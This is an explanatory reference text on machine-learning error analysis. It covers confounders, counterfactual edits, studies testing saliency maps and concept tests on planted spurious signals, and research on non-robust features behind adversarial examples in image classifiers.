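# Apparent and non-apparent features in model error analysis

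## What a reviewer sees in an error and what the model may be using

*Towards Automated Error Analysis* (Gao, Singh and Mooney, 2022) defines error analysis as examining the examples a machine learning system misclassified and understanding the causes of those errors. Engineers use it to decide what to repair next, and researchers use it to describe what a model cannot yet do. Understanding the causes is harder than reading the examples, because the property a reader notices in a wrong answer may not be the one that made it wrong.

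### How people usually read errors

The usual procedure is to collect wrong answers on data the model did not train on, read perhaps a hundred, note what they share and fix the biggest group. In the course lesson *carrying out error analysis*, the machine learning teacher Andrew Ng works through a cat detector that mistakes some dogs for cats. If 50 of 100 misclassified pictures show dogs, solving the dog problem could bring a 10% error rate down to 5%, and the counting takes five or ten minutes. In the draft textbook *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng tells readers to add categories during the review. For example, a reviewer may notice a lot of Instagram filters after a dozen pictures and add a column for them to the spreadsheet. Ng also suggests asking how, or whether, a human could have labelled the picture correctly.

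Error analysis of language models still relies on reading the model's work and identifying what went wrong. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) has developers read and annotate traces, the logged steps of a model's work, and build a list of failure types from their notes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) instead instructs a language model to read each response already marked incorrect and find the first major error.

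This is a sensible way to set priorities, because the count limits how much a repair could gain. If dogs make up 5% of the errors, work on dogs can remove at most 5% of them. But the count is not evidence that the named property caused the errors, and reviewers tend to explain errors by what they found difficult themselves. In the user study *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants did this with a text classifier's mistakes, attributing them to difficulties such as vague wording and missing context.

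*Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rondeau and Hazen, 2018) tested whether passages that are hard for people to read also produce questions that are hard for machines. It used the answers of six question-answering systems to about 10,500 questions on Wikipedia passages. It measured how well a property separates two groups of questions by AUC, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher on that property than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. School-grade readability separated the questions that all six systems answered exactly from the rest with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. One passage in the easy group, for example, defines prime elements of a commutative ring. A simple count of the question's words that also appeared near the answer did better, with an AUC of 0.60, or 0.70 when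 comparing only the easiest and hardest questions. The systems date from 2016 and 2017 and are long out of use, but a reviewer who goes by what a person would find difficult still risks misjudging what is difficult for a model.

Reviewers may not agree on what they see. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) had native speakers of eleven languages and a language model judge the same 179 attempts at maths problems. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right, with a kappa of 0.932 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum). Kappa was 0.093 on whether the model under test had noticed a key detail and then dropped it. Most of that gap came from the instructions. A second set of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659, and the judging model's agreement with that second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636 once it received the humans'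 instructions word for word. So reviewers who share a definition can apply a category consistently, but agreement can drop sharply when their definitions differ slightly.

### Apparent and non-apparent features

An *apparent feature* is a property of an input that a competent reviewer would notice and could name, such as snow in a photograph, a long question, or a dog. A *non-apparent feature* is a property that affects the model's output but that a reviewer would not notice, or would not suspect, from looking at the input. These definitions are specific to this reference, and similar terms have other meanings elsewhere. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure "invisible" when the user did not catch it, whatever its cause.

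A *surface cue* is an apparent feature that often occurs with an error, whether or not it causes the error. A *spurious signal*, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Food is an example for a network learning to recognise plates. Shortcuts can be apparent, like the food, or non-apparent.

Whether a feature is apparent depends on who is reviewing the error. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) make the related point in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that different users need different kinds of interpretable feature. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) included interviews with developers who worked with many types of data, and found that ordinary people can often tell what went wrong in pedestrian detection or image captioning, but rarely in financial data or signal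 processing. X-rays fall in between, because a radiologist can describe a failure that a layperson would miss.

A cause can escape inspection in three ways.

People may be unable to perceive a feature that a model uses. For example, they often can't see how strongly a photograph has been JPEG-compressed. An image network turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. The embedding is one set of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of 47 networks to recover facts about how a photo was taken and processed. For some networks trained on images paired with text, the classifiers picked the right one of six compression levels more than 80% of the time.

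A reviewer may see the feature a model is using without suspecting that it matters. A purse without a buckle is still a purse, so few reviewers would think to record "no buckle" when describing an error. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) found that a standard image classifier missed 31% of purses overall and 42% of those that scored low on a feature apparently representing the buckle. Singla and colleagues interpreted the feature using heatmaps of where it was active. These are similar to an *attribution map*, a picture that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. They present the finding as a correlation and did not test whether adding buckles to purses changed the classifier's output.

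The cause of an error may also lie outside the input, in the training data, the network or the marking. In two of the translations that Beesetty used, Bengali and Chinese, a clause was missing from the maths problem, but the reference answer still assumed it. The models solved the problem as translated, and the judging model recorded many of the mismatches as reasoning errors. A reviewer who reads only the translated question can't see that a clause is missing. Such causes are not strictly features of the input, so "non-apparent cause" is a better name for them than "non-apparent feature".

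Faulty marking is common enough to rule out first. For *BEAR-Bench*, a test of reasoning about business and scientific documents, Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues (2026) flagged every question on which three or more models gave the same answer and the marking system marked all the answers wrong. Of the flagged questions, 99% had an incorrect or ambiguous reference answer. Gao and colleagues found a picture question that asked where some boys in football kit were, and "field" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "soccer field". In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), human annotators had mislabelled 58 of the 340 misclassified posts that the researchers read.

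### Four claims about a feature and an error

Suppose a reviewer has named a feature. The evidence might then support any of four claims:

1. The feature is common among the errors.
2. The feature is more common among the errors than among the successes.
3. The model encodes the feature, meaning that someone can read it out of the model's activations.
4. Changing the feature, with all else fixed, changes how often the model errs.

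Only the last of these makes the feature a *cause of the error*. This follows the standard account of causation, in which A is a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values changes the likelihood of B while everything else stays constant. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) explains this account for readers in medicine.

Reading errors alone can establish only the first claim, because it doesn't show the base rate, which is how often the feature occurs in the data as a whole. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair software with visual interfaces, found that the agent had left gaps in checking its own work in 82 of 84 sampled failures (98%). The same gaps appeared in 36 of 41 successes (88%), so they were more common in failures, but by much less than the failures alone suggest.

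*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) documents how easily researchers make this mistake. Its survey of ten papers with error analyses found that each rested on 50 to 200 errors, frequently under 5% of the total. It then examines a popular explanation for the failures of BiDAF, a question-answering model of the time. On this explanation, the model recognises that a question wants, say, a person's name, but gets distracted by another person in the passage. Four of the ten experts in the paper's user study independently proposed a version of it. The explanation fits 192 errors, 5.7% of the model's total, and a reviewer who saw those 192 would probably investigate no further. But over the whole dataset, BiDAF gave exactly the right answer 80% of the time when the answer was a name, date or similar entity, and 79% of the time when the passage also held another entity of the same type.

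The comparison between 79% and 80% is less sensitive than it looks, because the 80% includes the questions behind the 79%. Rondeau and Hazen counted rivals instead of only noting whether any were present, and found that the share of easy questions falls as the number of rivals rises, though the effect is weak (AUCs of about 0.6). Distractors are a poor general explanation for the errors on these questions, but they may still explain some of them.

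To find out which, Wu and colleagues used a *counterfactual edit*, a change to one property of an input, such as the blur of a background or the name of a parameter in code, made to see whether the output changes. They replaced the distractor with a "#" in each of the 192 passages. The model switched to the correct answer in 91 cases (48%). In 56 it moved to a different wrong answer, nearly always another distractor, and in 45 it still chose the same place in the text, which now held the "#". So distractors did contribute to many of these errors, even though their presence barely separates errors from successes. The 48% probably overstates their contribution, because removing the words a model chose pushes it towards some other answer, and its second choice may be the right one. Estimating the effect on the error *rate* would also require edits to passages that the model had read correctly.

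Edits can also change non-apparent features. Painting the snow out of a photograph and saving the file again also changes its compression, which image networks encode. The comparison is fairer if the unedited photograph is saved again in the same way.

The third claim, that a model encodes a feature, is the easiest to over-read, because finding information in a network can seem like evidence that the network uses it. A model uses information only if its answers depend on it. Ramos and colleagues tested both encoding and use. Software that resizes a photo follows one of several rules for filling in pixels. Using the better networks' embeddings, they could identify which of four rules the software had followed at well above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the choice of rule mostly had no significant effect on what the networks recognised in the picture. Compression did affect recognition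 in some networks, whose accuracy dropped markedly when a test photo had the same compression as pictures of other things and a different compression from pictures of its own kind.

### Snow and two cameras

The first three claims can be true of a feature when the fourth is false, as in this invented example. A model classifies 1,000 photographs taken with two cameras, and 500 of them show snow. Camera B, used mostly in the mountains, took 400 of the snow pictures and 100 of the others. Camera A took the remaining 100 snow pictures and 400 others. The model fails on 20% of camera B's pictures and 2% of camera A's, whether or not they show snow.

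| | Errors with snow | Errors without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 2 of 100 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Camera B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both cameras | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |

A reviewer who reads the 110 errors finds snow in 82 of them, or 75%. A more careful reviewer also checks the 890 successes and finds snow in 418, or 47%. Snow would also stand out on the measures that Singla and colleagues use to rank groups of failures. Its *error coverage* (the share of all errors that fall in the group) is 75%, and its *error rate* is 16.4%, against a *base error rate* of 11% for the whole set. Any competent image network encodes snow. All of this suggests that the snow pictures are a *slice* (a subset of the data whose members share some property) on which the model does badly, and the natural repair is to collect more of them.

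Erasing the snow from all 500 pictures would not fix any errors. The model would still fail on 20% of the 400 pictures from camera B and 2% of the 100 from camera A, for the same total of 82 errors.

In the table, the failure rate is 2% for camera A and 20% for camera B, with or without snow. The gap in the bottom row comes entirely from the mix of cameras. Camera B took four-fifths of the snow pictures, so their failure rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. It took one-fifth of the others, so their rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

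The camera is a *confounder*, a third factor associated with both the surface cue and the error, which makes the cue look like a cause. In a medical example from Castro and colleagues, sunlight raises vitamin D and also damages skin cells. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but taking supplements would not affect the damage. The association disappears among people with the same sun exposure, just as the effect of snow disappears within each camera.

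Ruling out the snow as the cause does not show that the camera is. B's owner may have taken the photos at dusk, for example. Shooting the same scenes with both cameras would settle the question, and Ramos and colleagues ran a very similar test. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and asked networks to find each photo's counterpart in a collection. The networks did worse when the other photos in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. A network with a near-perfect score could fall below 0.85. Since the scenes stayed the same, the difference must come from the cameras, but cameras differ in many ways and the test does not show which of them matter.

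*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applies comparison within groups to a network trained to detect fractures in hip X-rays. The network reached an AUC of 0.78, while other networks identified the scanner model from the same images with an AUC of 1.00. The researchers then built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were matched on more and more variables. The AUC for fractures was 0.76 after matching on age and sex, and 0.67 after also matching on pain, recent falls and body mass index. When hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order were matched as well, it fell to 0.52, no better than guessing. Almost all of the network's apparent ability to detect fractures therefore depended on these patient and hospital variables.

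Matching does not lower every model's performance. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on an earlier fracture detector from another group, its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer recorded variables to match on. The method is limited because it can only match on variables that were recorded. If no one had recorded which camera took each photograph, a reviewer would have had only the bottom row of the table.

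## Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds: testing explanation tools on planted causes

Matching and counterfactual edits start from a feature someone has already thought of. When reviewers have no such feature in mind, they often turn to explanation tools, which produce a picture, a score or a list of examples indicating what a trained model relies on. Early demonstrations were encouraging. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used a tool called LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used attribution maps to show that another network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

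Such demonstrations are hard to check, because with ordinary training data nobody knows for certain what a model depends on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this by planting the cause themselves. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it responds to a hospital's tag on the X-rays. They asked whether explanation tools would help her discover the tag.

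### Planting the cause

The experiments used three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. In each task, the researchers chose one class, such as pre-puberty hands, and added a signal to its training images. The signal was a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. None of these is relevant to the task, so all three are spurious signals.

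Pasting tags into training data does not guarantee that a network will depend on them. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured the dependence with a *spurious score*:

SC = P( f(x with the signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the model chooses for image x, and j is the class that carried the signal in training. The score is estimated by adding the signal to images that lack it and that the model does not assign to class j, then finding the fraction that the model now assigns to j. For example, if a model places 150 untagged hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty group and moves 135 of them into it once they have a tag, its score is 135/150, or 0.9.

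This is a counterfactual edit repeated over a whole set of images. A high score shows that the tag changes the model's answers, so the tag would cause errors on tagged X-rays of younger or older children. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

### What the maps showed

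With both kinds of model in hand, the researchers could compare explanations for models that differed in a known way. They defined three measures of how similar two explanations are:

- **Known-signal detection (K-SSD)** compares a spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern (CCM)** compares the maps that a spurious and a normal model produce for the same untagged image. It represents a reviewer who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. A high score is bad, because the spurious model's maps look normal.
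- **False alarm (FAM)** compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the map would cast suspicion on a model that ignores the tag. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ideal tag-only map.

For attribution maps, the similarity score is SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They tested four ways of making maps. An input gradient measures how much the model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages such gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network. For the tag on hand X-rays, they scored as follows:

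| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM (high is bad) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM (high is bad) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT (high is bad) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The detection scores of 0.65 to 0.81 mean that a spurious model's maps mark the tag when the reviewer picks a tagged image. But the maps of a normal model, which ignores the tag, also resemble the tag-only map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog pictures, the difference almost disappears. With input gradients, the normal model's maps match the tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than the spurious model's maps do (0.71). A reviewer who sees a brightly marked tag on one of those pictures therefore learns very little about whether the model uses it.

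The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that maps of untagged images would not alert a reviewer. That follows for Guided Backprop, which scored 0.75, but the other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, so their maps for the two models look rather different. A reviewer would still have to recognise the difference as a fault, usually without a normal model for comparison, and maps for two normal models may also differ.

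The maps failed to reveal blur even when the researchers knew where to look. Detection scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks and four methods. Another appendix table appears to make the same comparison for hand X-rays but lists much higher scores, 0.49 to 0.92, with no explanation for the gap, so the blur scores are less reliable than the tag scores. Adebayo and colleagues call blur "non-visible", though people can often see that a background is blurred but have no reason to suspect it. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, which a reviewer could easily take to mean that the model was using the scenery rather than the blur.

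### Concept tests and training examples

The study also tested two kinds of tool that do not draw maps. A *concept test* checks whether a model's answer responds to a property the reviewer has named. The study used TCAV, which trains a simple classifier to separate the model's activations for images with the property from its activations for other images. This gives a direction associated with the property. TCAV then measures how the model's score for a class changes when the activations move in that direction.

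TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It struggled with blur even when they tested for it by name. The researchers also tested six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist. A statistical test on these anatomical concepts alone could not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones, so an engineer who tested only medically sensible concepts would have found nothing wrong. A related tool, ACE, proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

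*Training-point ranking* estimates which training images most affected the model's answer to a test image. When the test image contained a planted signal, spurious models had more top-ranked training images with that signal than normal models did. This was true of blur as well as the tag and stripes. The reviewer still has to choose a test image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images share. A common check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. That share was higher in the spurious models, so the check could mislead reviewers by making those models look more trustworthy.

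### Two hundred people judge a model

These measures compare explanations with each other, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

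| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who were warned about possible signals and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. Without the warning, no explanation led people to reject it.

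The explanations did affect people who had no warning, whose median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Training-point ranking seems to have caused general doubt, because the normal model's rating also fell to 3. Maps and concept scores lowered only the spurious model's rating, so they may have helped a little. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much, and people judging dog breeds may not behave like radiologists or engineers working on their own models.

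### Evidence that people may not be able to see

The participants may have failed because the explanations contained no evidence of the fault, or because people could not see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities. They also criticised the earlier measures for using different units for maps, concepts and training examples, and for having no clear zero point. In a toy test, heatmaps made of pure noise scored 0.965 or higher on all three SSIM measures, nearly as high as ideal heatmaps.

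Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that depended on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labelled spurious or normal, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe, or random noise over every pixel. The researchers tested heatmaps, training examples and a tool that extracts concepts from a network's activations.

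| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is above chance, including those for noise, the signal most like Adebayo's blur. Most surprisingly, on 3D shapes the classifier identified the spurious models at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes that had never carried it in training. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a fault in these heatmaps.

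This changes how to interpret the user study more than it changes the study's practical lesson. The explanations can contain evidence of a spurious signal, even in images without it, and people may be unable to see that evidence. But the classifier learned from 140 labelled models, half of which shared the signal it was trained to detect. The engineer with the arthritis model would have no such training set for a signal that nobody has thought of. The authors also did not ask people to read the explanations, so their claim about what people can perceive rests on their own inspection.

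### Maps that mark whatever stands out

Both papers are from 2022, and their networks and tools are older still. The false-alarm result has held up in a larger test by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They made three datasets of cat and dog pictures, using a watermark like the one in the 2019 horse example. In the first dataset, the watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it helped to predict the answer. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the first dataset learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

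The maps hardly reflected this. Using five attribution methods, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 when a watermark was present and about 1 when it was not, regardless of which dataset the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been predictive or equally common on both animals accounted for only 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

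The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. In another test, the researchers stored the same pictures with dark and light values swapped and trained new networks on them. These performed as well as the earlier networks, but three of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. One of the three did so only for networks trained on pictures with watermarks. The watermark was more common on horses, but on this evidence the 2019 map would probably have marked it whether or not the network was using it, so the map alone did not establish that the network relied on it.

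Some of the importance that the maps give the watermark may be real. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had one, with an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark affected their answers even though they had not learned it as a shortcut. A map that highlights the watermark in such a network correctly shows that the network is sensitive to it, but misleadingly suggests that the network learned it as a shortcut. The study used one type of network and default settings, and some methods may do better. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which differs from the usual approach by tying its maps to particular training images, found that the maps increasingly highlighted a planted patch as the patch became more common in training. The patch was also known in advance, and the pictures tested contained it.

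### The right region and the wrong feature

Even a map that marks the right place doesn't show what the model uses there. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Mask of Truth* by hiding parts of medical images. They trained one network on complete chest X-rays and others on X-rays with either the lungs or everything except the lungs blacked out. Some masks followed the outline of the lungs, and others were rectangles that hid it.

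All the networks performed well on images with the same masking as their training images. For fluid around the lungs, AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, including for networks trained on images without lungs. Predictions from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of only 0.72. For all five conditions tested, the network trained on complete X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images of lungs alone.

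Some of this performance may not come from shortcuts, because an enlarged heart, for example, is still visible when the lungs are masked along their outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked images. The resident found the condition in only 2 of 35 cases with the lungs masked, and one of those was an enlarged heart. A single reader can't settle what is medically visible, but the networks were clearly using something in these images that the resident was not.

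The attribution maps explained part of it. For enlarged hearts, some maps marked a pacemaker, a shortcut doctors would understand. When the lungs were hidden, others marked patches at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues note that such maps may miss scanner noise, since each map explains one image and the noise affects the whole image. The maps may also miss other information spread through an image, including the traces that let networks identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

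The network that diagnosed glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye at first seemed to be using the right information. Doctors diagnose the disease by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with a hollow inside it called the cup. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Networks trained and tested with the disc hidden performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, while a network that saw only the disc reached 0.78. The maps of complete photographs also marked the disc, along with parts of the eye's border.

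Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The network was therefore responding to the size of the visible area, which matched the size of the disc in its training images. A map that marks the disc looks the same whether the network is comparing the disc with the cup or only measuring the disc's size. The experiment does not prove that the network trained on complete photographs uses disc size, because those photographs have no mask with an edge to measure, but it does show why a correctly placed map is not enough to rule that out.

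Saliency maps that highlight sensible places are equally poor at flagging individual mistakes, according to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). This study used no planted signals. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions by each network at that hospital and at sites in California and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were wrong. For each finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct findings from false ones.

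At the training hospital, the map score barely separated wrong answers from correct ones, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks. The model's own confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the map score to a confidence-based warning system never improved its AUC by more than about 0.01, and in Vietnam it made the warnings for the convolutional network worse. That network's more concentrated maps had accompanied wrong answers slightly more often at the training hospital, but in Vietnam they accompanied correct ones.

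According to Chapagai and colleagues, the maps fail overall because a confident false finding rests on something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map marks it just as it would mark real disease. Their measure is crude because it covers the whole chest and can't detect when a map marks the wrong part of a lung. They also did not test how doctors would use the maps. A common objection to older maps is that some stay almost the same after researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones, as *RoentMod* (2025) recounts. That objection does not apply to the maps in Chapagai's study, which changed completely in a test of this kind but still did not identify the errors.

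### Searching without naming a suspect

Adebayo's engineer could have found the tag if she had known to test for it, so several newer methods are meant to search more widely. One approach is to look for patterns across many maps. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that averaging the maps can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. SpRAy instead sorts the maps into clusters, which a person then checks for suspicious strategies. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

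Concept testing has made more progress. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) test tens of thousands of concepts at once, including the 20,000 most common English words. A separate model trained on images and captions estimates how strongly each word applies to each image, so nobody has to collect examples by hand. As in TCAV, the method then finds a direction for each word in the tested model's activations and measures how the model's answer responds to it. A strict statistical threshold limits the false positives from so many tests.

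Janizek and colleagues checked the method with planted features, such as colour and shape, in models that answer questions about images. They trained the models on images where one feature predicted a particular answer, then audited them on images where it predicted the opposite answer. This reversal would tend to mislead a method that looks only at which features accompany which answers. Such a method gave the correct direction of the feature's effect in 18% of cases, compared with 92% for the new method. The new method failed on features defined by position, such as left or right, which a map can show.

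The researchers then applied it to a model that classified photographs of skin lesions. Among the concepts that pushed the model towards "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura", a kind of purple rash. The images that matched these words most strongly actually showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. To test whether the ink affected the model's answers, the researchers drew purple dots on generated pictures of plain skin, and the model became more likely to answer "malignant". When the prompt included worked examples, the dots still had this effect on darker skin but not on lighter skin, as the concept scores had predicted.

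This method goes further than the 2022 concept tests because it found the ink without anyone naming it first. A person still had to recognize that "purpura" meant ink, and an edit was needed to confirm that the ink changed the answer. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies usually do not give for their commercial models. It can only search for properties that a word on the list at least roughly describes, which is a serious limitation when people cannot perceive the feature.

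## Images whose labels all look wrong: predictive patterns people cannot see

Image networks may use patterns that people can't see and so have no words for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that standard image datasets contain such patterns and that networks learn them because they help predict the right answer.

The paper starts with *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Many researchers had treated these errors as flaws in the network, caused, for example, by overfitting to limited training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alterations often change something in the image that actually predicts its label.

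### Useful and robust features

The paper defines a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. It considers two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, and scales every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is *useful* if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so it helps to predict the label. A useful feature is *robustly useful* if

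E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is a change to the image, Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" takes the lowest value they can produce. The feature must still predict the label after every image undergoes the worst allowed change.

Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If no allowed change affects the feature, the second formula also gives 0.6. If an allowed change can reverse the feature on every image, then in the worst case it never matches the label, and the second formula gives −1. The feature is then useful but *non-robust*.

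These definitions involve human perception only through the choice of Δ(x), which in the experiments contains changes too small to notice. If one of those changes reverses a feature, a person comparing the two images sees no difference, so that non-robust feature is non-apparent. Robust features can be non-apparent too, such as the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo's experiments, which would remain after a tiny change to the pixels.

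*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two reasons people miss non-robust features. Human vision may not be sharp enough, or people may be unable to grasp fine detail spread across a whole image.

Standard training adjusts a network only to reduce its errors on the training labels, so it does not favour features people can see. *Adversarial training* instead uses a version of each image with small changes chosen to make the network's error as large as possible within a set limit. It produces a *robust model*, which depends less on non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues' standard model classified 95.3% of ordinary test images correctly and their robust model 90.8%. After small adversarial changes to the images, the scores fell to 4.5% and 82.5%. The robust model's lower score on ordinary images fits the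 idea that it lost useful information, although the harder training task could also have lowered the score.

### Training on the wrong labels

The central experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary pictures. It had five steps:

1. The researchers trained a standard network on correctly labelled images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image.
3. They altered the image very slightly, so that the network assigned it to the target class.
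4. They relabelled the altered image as the target class. A dog altered towards "frog" still looked like a dog but now had the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on the relabelled images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The alterations were tiny. If the largest allowed change were spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each value would move by a little over 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

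In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the target class at random. In the other they always chose the next class in the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every cat a "deer". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs of animals into nine classes. The new networks' accuracies on ordinary test images were as follows:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
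|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet is harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories in that dataset are dogs. If the test set has the same proportions, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%. A network trained on the shifted labels would not learn to do that, since every dog picture had another label, but the CIFAR-10 result is still clearer.

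Shifted labels are a stricter test than random labels because the visible content of the training images consistently predicts the wrong answer, rather than being almost unrelated to the label. A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would classify ordinary dogs as frogs. The CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of ordinary test images and the correct answer for 43.7%.

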